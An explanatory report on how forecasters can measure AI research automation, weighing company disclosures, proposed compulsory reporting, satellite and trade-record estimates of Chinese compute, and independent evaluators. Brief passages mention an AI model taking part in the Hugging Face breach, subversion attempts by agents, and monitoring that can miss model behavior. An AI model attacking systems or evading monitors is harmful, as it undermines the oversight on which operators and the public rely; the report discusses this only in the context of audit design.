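Some companies have started to publish such figures voluntarily. The best known is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Chan, Winter and colleagues describe this as work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, and put the share at 1 percent in March. Anthropic made the estimate using ratings from its own models.

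OpenAI published a different figure in November. In October, its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives 23 percent for March.

OpenAI's percentage is almost twice Anthropic's, but this does not mean that OpenAI has automated almost twice as much of its research, because the two percentages have different denominators. Anthropic divides by all its research work, while OpenAI divides by the tasks of a certain length that staff gave to agents.

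A laboratory might have 1,000 research tasks in a month, each of which would take a person three hours. If staff gave 565 of them to agents and the agents finished 260 without help, the laboratory could truthfully report 46 percent (260/565) by OpenAI's method or 26 percent (260/1,000) by a method like Anthropic's. If staff had given agents only 100 tasks and the agents had finished 46 without help, the first figure would still be 46 percent, but the second would be less than 5 percent.

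The example treats work that Claude "led" as work it finished without help, which is only a rough match. But it does show that OpenAI's figure depends on what staff choose to delegate. As agents improve, researchers will probably give them harder tasks, so the success rate could stay flat or fall.

The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If the agents did only these two kinds of work, an average of 46 percent would mean that 39 percent of their tasks were checks. If staff raised that share to 60 percent, the average would rise to 57 percent even if the agents did not improve.

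The trends disagree even more than the levels. A percentage can't grow exponentially for long, so a forecaster might extrapolate the odds instead, which are

p / (1 − p)

for a share p. Between March and August, the odds for Anthropic's measure roughly doubled every month. Between March and October, the odds for OpenAI's grew about 16 percent a month. If both trends continued, Anthropic's measure would reach 90 percent in January 2027 and OpenAI's in early 2028. Two points are far too few for either projection, but the gap of a year shows how much the choice of measure matters. Someone who joined the figures into one industry series, with 26 percent in August and 46 percent in October, would get an increase that neither company had reported.

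A planner cannot tell from either figure whether the industry has reached RAND's 50 percent tripwire, because neither company measures the share of research that AI has "substantially automated".

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, the company's agents finished fewer than half of a set of much shorter tasks. These results are compatible, because a system can complete some three-day tasks and still fail at many three-hour ones. But a forecaster who had only the September announcement would probably have guessed a much higher success rate on the shorter tasks.

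The companies could fix much of this with little effort. If each one published how many tasks of each length it had, how many it gave to agents, and how many the agents finished without help, anyone could calculate both kinds of percentage. The companies would also need to agree on what counts as a task and what counts as help, which is harder.

### How well insiders judge their own speed

Several of these measures depend on what staff believe about their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and others, reports a randomized trial in which METR tested such beliefs in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools.

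The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Before they started, they expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

This result is out of date as a measure of how useful AI is, because the agents of late 2026 are far more capable than the tools in the trial. METR tried to update it with a larger experiment, which it began in August 2025 and reported on in February 2026. Programmers returning from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 percent less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect.

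METR considered even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR decided to redesign the experiment and said AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

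The original trial is still useful evidence about self-assessment, because skilled people misjudged even the direction of the effect, though they had just finished the work. This doesn't mean that staff at AI companies exaggerate now. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that people may also underestimate the help they get once they are used to it. Survey estimates could then start too high and drift too low, making automation appear to slow down when it was speeding up.

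The follow-up suggests that better measurement may also be difficult inside the companies. To measure how much AI speeds up research, someone has to do comparable research without it. If volunteers outside the companies already turn down paid work that forbids AI, a frontier developer is unlikely to make its best researchers work without it.

Even a perfect measure of staff productivity would not show how much faster AI progresses. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress by raising staff productivity would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. If the observed gain were fourfold, the required gain would be 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. Its guess is that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough, which is an eighth of what Anthropic's estimate would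 imply. It also doubts that the fourfold figure is real.

A simple model shows why the conversion is so difficult. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s).

The speedup is only 1.35 when s is 26 percent, but it is 2 at 50 percent, 10 at 90 percent and 20 at 95 percent. Once s is high, an increase of five percentage points can therefore double the pace, even though it would look small in a quarterly report. The model does not include compute shortages, which could hold back progress at any value of s. In its September post, OpenAI similarly expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of research activity because research has many possible bottlenecks.

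Developers know much more than outsiders about what their systems do, but perhaps only somewhat more about what this means for the pace of progress. When METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence in October 2026, researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

### A proposal to make disclosure compulsory

Companies that publish this data by choice can stop or change their methods at any time. RAND calls this a collective action problem, because each laboratory may withhold data if it fears helping competitors or attracting regulators. RAND would start with industry coordination, possibly through voluntary commitments or information-sharing that the government arranges.

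Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants a law requiring AI developers to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the proposal on October 26 in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. ARI had already published detailed terms in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). These cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, which ARI expects to be a handful of companies.

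ARI's timetable comes from securities law. Each company would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in its research automation. The reports would center on measures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of research. Companies would also report what share of AI output a human examined. They could add their own estimates, such as the number of human hours that AI replaced, but only as a supplement, which is the right priority given the results of METR's trial.

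This proposal is much closer to what forecasters need than any reporting duty now in force. Claude's share of Anthropic's work went from 1 to 26 percent in five months, so an annual report could have missed the whole rise, while quarterly reports would have shown it in progress. If the rules defined a material change as ten percentage points, Anthropic would also have filed at about 11 and 21 percent. ARI leaves such definitions to regulators, and much of the proposal's value depends on them, because a vague definition would let each company decide which changes to report.

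The burden on developers is the weaker of the two main objections. Large developers already track their spending and compute, so reporting the first two metrics in the table would take little extra work beyond adopting common categories. Even MiniMax and Z.ai, which are far smaller than OpenAI, have disclosed their research compute spending. Reporting every subversion attempt or running a survey after every major decision would take much more work, but regulators could leave those requirements for later without losing much that forecasters need.

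A more serious objection is that collecting these figures could expose company secrets. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate compute distribution as highly sensitive, since it could show a rival how productive a company's research is and which research it is prioritizing. A government office that held these figures for every frontier developer would be an obvious target for spies. ARI would protect the filings with security controls and exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests, though the exemption would not stop hackers.

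The companies' behavior suggests that they can safely share some of this data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a public snapshot of how much research AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates compute. Compute allocation is close to the metric that Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate as highly sensitive. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that it won't share everything. It is probably sensible for developers to share totals but not methods. For example, a regulator can ask what share of compute goes to agents without asking what the agents have discovered.

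Compulsory reports would also give companies a reason to understate how much of their research is automated. ARI's blueprint would penalize knowingly false statements but not truthful disclosures alone. Findings from the reports could still lead to tighter reporting duties and stricter safety standards, and a company could avoid some of these requirements by classifying agents' work as ordinary experiments. Auditors would need the underlying job records to detect this, and ARI's plan would give them access when a filing warranted a closer look.

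Forecasters outside government would get little from ARI's plan, because the public would see only a summary of the safety and oversight category and an annual report of combined figures. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, instead recommends that companies publicly share information about trends in research automation. As a compromise, the government could publish the combined figures every quarter, after a three-month delay. With five companies in the total, each could subtract its own figure and work out the average of the other four, but not which of them was ahead.

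## What intelligence methods add

A government that wants to learn about foreign developers, or about what domestic ones leave out of their reports, needs information that nobody has volunteered. Intelligence agencies collect it from trade and procurement records, satellites, intercepted messages and informants. Analysts then list the explanations that fit the evidence, look for facts that would rule some of them out, and state how sure they are of what remains. Under the common standard of American agencies, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. Analysts state separately how good the evidence is.

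Much of this work needs no secrecy. Anyone can buy satellite photographs or search customs data, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database built on satellite images, permits and other open sources. Secret collection can also cover a company's messages or meetings, but outsiders can't check the results.

### A data center in Inner Mongolia

Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, runs a large data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the data center's computing capacity without help from the company.

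The researchers started with commercial satellite images of the campus, which has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, so a building full of them needs a lot of cooling. The researchers excluded the buildings in the northern zone because they have few cooling towers, which left four buildings.

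Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. From the type, size and number of cooling units, the researchers estimated that the four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's database entry, multiplies such capacity estimates by about 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use in the area, which gives about 217 megawatts.

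The researchers then had to decide which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the tower fans had colored ghost images, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite records one color after another. On this evidence, the first building was running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August 18, which brought the total to 170 megawatts. The fourth should open in December.

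Photographs of a roof can't show which chips are underneath. The researchers assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. That gave 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C performs about as well as 0.76 of an H100, so

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents,

and the older chips bring the total to about 81,000. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which Cottier and Bye rank as the largest in the world.

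The 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a 3.9-fold range. It is proportionally wider than the interval for any of the five American developers whose capacity Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. Part of the uncertainty comes from fan speed, since TechSpot reports that the cooling model's estimates can vary by a factor of two depending on it. The main conclusion still holds, because even 141,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

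The chip mix is the weakest step. The estimate implies that Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Nvidia's GB200 needs about 0.8 kilowatts, based on the figures Epoch AI used for OpenAI. If the same three buildings held GB200s, they would have about 206,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5 times the estimate. Cottier and Bye consider their figure plausible because it would require about 11 percent of the 910C chips Huawei had sold, but this check uses the same sales estimates as the chip mix.

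A forecaster also can't get China's total computing from one site. At least two other Chinese data centers are probably about as large, and some Chinese developers rent computing abroad, which satellite images of China would not show. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

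### Nvidia's assurances about Megaspeed

Horinger's computing capacity would be very different if it held Nvidia's best chips, so it matters how many of them reach China. The Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, has never been legal to ship there without an American license. Until December 2026, Nvidia maintained that nobody was diverting its most advanced chips to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle.

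The dispute centers on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). American officials began investigating in 2024 whether it was routing chips to Chinese buyers. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

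Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed the following month. That November, it told reporters its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, compares these statements with what Bloomberg's reporters found. According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips that same November. Nvidia had also given American officials a count of the chips it sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told the reporters they had no Megaspeed hardware.

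The 17,544 chips are equivalent to about 44,000 H100s (about 2.5 each), more than half of Horinger's estimated capacity. But several explanations fit the trade records. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since let it send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, though these chips would fill about 244 server racks, which is a large quantity for spares. A hardware partner may have delivered machines it already had, which could have happened without Nvidia breaking its own ban. Someone may have filled in the customs forms incorrectly. Chips that arrive in Malaysia may also stay there.

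Loan documents provided evidence from inside China. The Business Times reports that a Chinese firm offered a GB300 rack, identified by its serial number, as collateral for a $14 million loan. The rack was in a Shanghai data center with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. This is strong evidence that Blackwell chips reached China, but it gives little idea of how many. One rack holds 72 chips, or about 180 H100-equivalents, which is 0.2 percent of Horinger's total.

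On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had long denied it. He maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain.

| Claim | Public evidence | Standing in early December 2026 |
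|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips reached China in breach of export controls | Huang's testimony; loan documents | Established |
| Megaspeed imported GB300 chips after Nvidia's ban | Malaysian trade records | Reported; explanation unclear |
| Nvidia's count of partner sales was 50,000 too low | Bloomberg's reporting | Reported |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | American investigation; trade blacklist | Alleged; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
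| Nvidia knew of diversion when it made the sales | None public | Unproven |

The blacklisting is weaker evidence than it sounds. In late November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts what they can buy. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't state that any took place. As for what Nvidia knew, Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) reports that a Republican senator wants the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would show what officials had told it.

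If Bloomberg is right about the count, Nvidia's report to the government erred in Nvidia's favor, and outsiders caught the error using records the company didn't control. Forecasters still can't quantify the computing capacity of the chips in China. The 50,000 uncounted chips would equal about 60 percent of Horinger's capacity if they were H100s, or 150 percent if they were GB300s. Nobody has shown publicly where they are.

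### Would anyone notice an undeclared site?

Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need huge buildings and rely on few suppliers, Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each item under nuclear export controls. Belfield expected a frontier training run in 2030 to need about five gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. He concedes that his proposals would be much less effective if developers made large gains in efficiency or learned to spread training across many sites.

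A site can matter without drawing five gigawatts. At 25 percent utilization, the Horinger buildings now running could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough to pass California's threshold. Kimi K2.5 took far less computation to train. About 3,000 H100-equivalents could repeat its training in 90 days, and at Horinger's efficiency they would draw around six megawatts, about as much as many ordinary data centers. Satellite images would therefore probably reveal a secret project that rivaled the leading companies but miss one that trained a model a few months behind theirs.

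Published research doesn't go much beyond this kind of judgment. Ansari considers power monitoring good enough today for coarse detection, since training draws a lot of electricity continuously for weeks. But no published study has measured how often the method misidentifies other heavy electricity users as AI. The best figure comes from easier conditions, where software with detailed data from inside a computing center recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested how well it does when someone disguises the work.

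Even 95 percent accuracy would leave many false alarms. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites that use a lot of power, and ten of them are secret AI data centers. A method that classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly would flag nine or ten of the secret sites and about 50 of the others, so only about one in six flagged sites would be a secret data center. Analysts would need purchase records, an informant or a closer look to tell which ones were.

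Researchers also cannot tell from the facilities they find how much they have missed. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and examined the largest candidates closely, but TechSpot reports that some facilities are too obscure to appear in any news story, rumor or database.

### The missile gap and the Soviet economy

Estimates of Chinese computing are too new to have a track record, but American estimates of Soviet strength have one because the government later declassified many of them.

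In early 1960, American intelligence agencies jointly forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned that year on the "missile gap" that such forecasts implied. In June 1961 the agencies put the number at 50 to 100, with the Air Force arguing for more and the Navy for far fewer. By September, satellites of the new Corona program had photographed much more of the country, and the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still above the true number of about four.

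The early forecasts were far off because analysts had photographs of only a small part of Soviet territory and reasoned from what Soviet factories could produce. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of their first, cumbersome missile and wait for a better one. Photographs corrected the count within months, but they could not have revealed that decision in advance.

Forecasters of Chinese computing could make the same mistake by estimating what Huawei could build instead of what it is building. Epoch AI mentions a report that the Horinger campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings, but only one new building was under construction in August, so Epoch AI projects growth only to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

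The CIA's economic estimates went wrong in a different way. The agency distrusted Soviet statistics and built its own accounts of the Soviet economy. Its *World Factbook* for 1990 put Soviet output at about 51 percent of American output in 1989. The economic historian Angus Maddison later put it at about 36 percent, and some economists gave even lower figures. Much of the disagreement was about how to convert rubles into dollars when Soviet goods were often of poor quality.

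The CIA estimated Soviet growth better than it estimated the size of the Soviet economy, because overestimating the size by a steady percentage doesn't distort the growth rate. It found that growth slowed from 5 or 6 percent a year in the 1950s to about 2 percent in the early 1980s, while official Soviet figures stayed well above the CIA's. Maddison's work is only a partial check on these estimates, because he relied on the CIA's growth figures for much of the period.

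Conversion also caused problems in estimates of military spending. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defense from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. Most of the change came from learning that weapons cost more rubles than its analysts had assumed, rather than from finding a larger military.

| What the agencies estimated | Estimate | Later figure | Error |
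|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in mid-1961, forecast in early 1960 | 140–200 | About 4 | 35 to 50 times too high |
| Missiles, June 1961 | 50–100 | About 4 | 13 to 25 times too high |
| Missiles, September 1961 | 10–25 | About 4 | 2.5 to 6 times too high |
| Soviet output as a share of American, 1989 | 51% | About 36% | 1.4 times too high |
| Defense share of the Soviet economy, before 1976 | 6–8% | 11–13% | About 1.7 times too low |

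The later figures for the economy are themselves estimates, so the last two errors are rough. Still, this record suggests that in a study like the one of Horinger, the count of buildings and cooling units deserves the most trust. The conversion into chips could easily be off by a factor of two, which is about what the researchers' own interval implies. A forecast of what Huawei will build several years from now deserves much less trust than either.

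### What photographs leave out

Images of Horinger don't show which models Huawei's customers train there, or whether the chips are training models at all. Developers with equal computing capacity can also get very different results. A new training method may be recorded in only a few files and known to only a few researchers, and an unreleased model can be stored on the same servers as last year's model.

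Intercepted messages or an informant could fill some of these gaps. A single well-placed source might reveal more about an unreleased model than years of imagery. But such access is hard to get and keep, so it is a poor basis for a regular data series. Sources may also exaggerate or pass on rumors, and analysts seldom have a second source to check them against.

Forecasters outside government will rarely see the results of government intelligence work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the American government secretly maintains a credible estimate of China's computing, which shows how little outside analysts know about what the government has. The government didn't declassify the Corona photographs until 1995, more than 30 years after they helped disprove the missile gap. Open-source work reaches forecasters sooner. Epoch AI published its full Horinger report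 on November 6, 80 days after the satellite image that showed the third building running.

American agencies also face legal limits at home, where most of the leading developers are. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police powers and internal security functions. Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence work, generally treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person" and restricts what agencies may collect about it. The government generally needs a court order to target such a company's communications for foreign intelligence, so officials can't intercept OpenAI's messages just to learn how good its next model is.

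American intelligence agencies have the least freedom to collect information inside the United States, but Congress can require companies there, such as OpenAI, to report to the government. These reports can cover methods and unreleased models, which photographs miss. The government would still have to check them. Ansari finds that neither the United States, the European Union nor Britain has an independent technical means of verifying the training compute that companies report. Belfield proposes that large data centers send auditors regular reports on how they use their chips, and that inspectors eventually visit to check the reports against the hardware. Researchers had to guess the chip types at Horinger, but an inspector with a legal right of entry could read them off the racks.

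## Combining the sources in one forecast

Until inspectors have the right to audit developers, a forecaster will often have two conflicting figures for the same training run, one from the developer and one from outside researchers. Statisticians usually combine such figures by weighting each by its precision, because choosing one discards information and a plain average treats both as equally good. Forecasters can use the same calculation to estimate the value of an audit.

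### Weighting a report against an estimate

Suppose a developer tells a government that it trained a model with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, while outside researchers estimate 3.2 × 10^26. The base-10 logarithms, 26.2 and 26.5, are easier to work with because errors in compute estimates tend to be multiplicative. On this scale, an estimate of twice the true value and one of half the true value are both off by 0.3.

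The outside estimate has a standard error of 0.3, which is reasonable for a closed model when researchers know the hardware. The developer's engineers can read their own logs, so their random error is only 0.05, or about 12 percent. But they may have left something out, and the forecaster thinks this could move the figure by about 0.2, a factor of 1.6, in either direction. The report's total error is therefore

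√(0.05² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.21.

Inverse-variance weighting gives each figure a weight of one divided by its squared error. That is about 23.5 for the report and 11.1 for the outside estimate, so the combined figure is

(23.5 × 26.2 + 11.1 × 26.5) / (23.5 + 11.1) ≈ 26.3,

with an error of 1 / √(23.5 + 11.1) ≈ 0.17. In ordinary units, the model took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, give or take a factor of 1.5.

If auditors check the developer's records and cut the possible bias to 0.05, the report's weight rises to 200, and the combined figure becomes 26.2 with an error of 0.07, or about 17 percent. Without an audit, the forecaster would need 17 independent outside estimates as good as the first to get that precision, and few groups make such estimates.

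| Possible bias in the report | Weight on the report | Combined figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 26.2 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 26.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 26.4 | 0.26 |

The forecaster has to judge how large the bias could be, and the answer depends on what they want to know. For the invented model in the discussion of self-reporting, the totals allowed by the European Commission's rules and the industry's rules are 0.08 apart on the log scale, while the full amount of compute is 0.65 above the lower of those totals. A possible bias of 0.2 is therefore more than enough for a forecaster who wants compute as the law defines it, but far too small for one who wants all the compute behind the model.

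### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes the bias is equally likely to go either way, so if a company has a reason to report a low figure, the forecaster should raise that figure before weighting it. Both figures must also be for the same quantity on the same date.

The weights also change when the forecaster wants a growth rate, because a constant bias cancels. The report's error in the yearly change is then only 0.07, while the outside estimates have an error of 0.42 if their errors are unrelated from year to year. The report should therefore get about two-thirds of the weight for the level of compute and 97 percent for its growth.

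The calculation's most important assumption is that the report's errors and the outside estimate's errors are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.5, the combined figure's true error is 0.21, no better than the report's own, but the forecaster still believes it is 0.17.

Outside estimates are often correlated with developers' reports. Epoch AI's best estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity, for example, starts from OpenAI's power figures. Two sources can also leave out the same work. Multiplying a model's size by the amount of its training data misses most of the reinforcement learning, and so does a company report that covers only pre-training. A forecaster can check for dependence by asking whether the company could have changed the outside figure by misreporting its own. Misreporting would not change an estimate built from satellite images of cooling towers.

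A very large disagreement between the sources is a reason not to average them. With these errors, the two figures should typically differ by about 0.36, so a gap of 0.3 is normal. If the outside estimate were 27.2, the gap would be almost three times the typical one. The formula would still give 26.5, but that would probably be wrong whichever source was right. The forecaster would do better to find out what one of the sources had left out.

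### The payroll survey and the tax records

Economists have had this problem with American jobs figures for decades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics runs a fast monthly survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, according to American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare*. A slower count comes from the unemployment insurance tax records that nearly all employers must file with their states. Once a year, the bureau resets the survey's figure for March to match the tax records.

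The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) describes the survey and tax counts as "independently derived", which makes comparing them informative. The bureau takes the level from the tax records and relies on the survey for changes since then. It doesn't average the two because the tax count is so nearly complete that it would get almost all the weight.

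The corrections are usually small, averaging 0.2 percent of employment over ten years and never passing 0.3 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). Then the bureau found that it had overcounted employment in March 2025 by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5 percent. Sheehan reports in *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000* that the bureau had cut its figures by 598,000 the year before.

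Forecasters can't wait a year for each correction, so they make their own. The bureau publishes a preliminary figure about five months before the final one, and for March 2025 it showed an overcount of 911,000 jobs. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference* (December 2025), Jerome Powell notes that employers had added an average of 40,000 jobs a month since April. He then subtracts an assumed overcount of 60,000 a month, which turns the gain into a loss of 20,000. He gives the cooling labor market as one reason for cutting interest rates that day.

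The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia uses the tax records as they come in, predicting the corrections to each state's figures every quarter. Its *Early Benchmarks for All 50 States and the District of Columbia*, from June 2026, found that job growth in late 2025 differed significantly from the survey's estimate in ten states and was higher in seven of them. The bank warns in *About the Early Benchmarks* that the sum of its state estimates is not an accurate measure of national employment, though large differences that persist for three quarters or more may hint at the direction of the national correction.

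That same month, Axios' *The labor market's quiet upgrade* (2026) quoted the economist Guy Berger, who wrote that he and the Fed had assumed another large downward correction and that this looked "increasingly incorrect". He estimated that the survey had missed about 230,000 jobs through the end of 2025. In August, the bureau's preliminary estimate was that the survey had overcounted jobs by 79,000 as of March 2026. Berger was wrong about the direction of the error for the full year, but right that the large overcounts had stopped.

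Anyone who had kept subtracting 60,000 jobs a month through March 2026 would have expected an overcount of 720,000, nine times the preliminary figure. Powell may still have been right in December, because the bureau had since reset its figures and changed how it estimates jobs at new businesses, which may have removed much of the error he was correcting for. A forecaster who reuses an old correction needs to check that the source still produces its figures the same way.

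AI forecasters could use the same system, with audited accounts or verified reports as the annual benchmark and outside estimates for the months between. Judged against Anthropic's share-offering documents, for example, the outside estimate of the company's compute spending in 2025 was 7 percent too low, so the natural correction is to add 8 percent to later estimates. This would have cut the error for the first quarter of 2026 from 10 percent to about 2 percent, but raised the error for the second quarter from 7 percent to about 16 percent, because that quarter's estimate was already too high.

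Carrying a correction forward works only if the outside researchers keep making the same error, such as assuming too low a price for chips. If last year's error was random, the correction adds it to this year's error. In the log example, that would raise the outside estimate's error from 0.3 to 0.42. A forecaster can't tell from one year's comparison which kind of error it was, whereas Powell had overcounts from several successive years.

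### Trust but verify

The payroll system works because tax records provide an independent check on the survey. Frontier AI has few such checks, and California is trying to create some. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the state's SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, an approach that Bommasani and colleagues first set out in their 2025 report for the governor. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims.

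The design was meant for safety policy, but it suits forecasting well. The developer supplies a figure with little random error, and the verifier reduces the possible bias, which is usually the larger problem. So far, California relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The Carnegie team concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. The law also does not require the figures that forecasters most want, so even a perfect verifier would mostly check descriptions of risk.

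California's legislature has passed SB 813, under which a state agency would certify independent verification organizations by January 2028. At the pace METR measured, time horizons will have grown about twelvefold by then. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* also gives an idea of the cost of verification. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of access to an AI model, which OpenAI provided free. The model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

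If the investigating model tends to miss the same behavior that OpenAI's monitoring missed, the audit's errors will correlate with the company's, and the audit will be weaker evidence than it appears. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly when researchers assigned them at random and paid them from a central fund. AI companies still choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

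### What embedded evaluators may publish

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with some of the access that its staff have. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified. Anthropic considers some information too commercially sensitive to publish, including information about compute and training, which is among the information a trend forecaster would most like to have.

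Despite these limits, access to a developer can provide evidence that outsiders lack, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an assessment in which a small METR team studied internal records for 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. An outsider could have found a similar change in public benchmark scores, but could hardly have ruled out that explanation without the company's compute figures.

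The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. On the simplest reading, the pace of progress doubled, and without that help it would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level.

These estimates are still very uncertain. Lorica reports that the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. Good access reduces doubts about whether the figures are true, but it doesn't settle how to interpret them. A forecaster should also be careful about averaging this result with public trends. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the doubling refers to progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result and the public trends probably share some benchmark scores.

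An evaluator can also change how forecasters read a company's own report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A forecaster who had only the company's report might have concluded that the models were still some way from that threshold.

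OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the program the company announced in November falls well short of that. One said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

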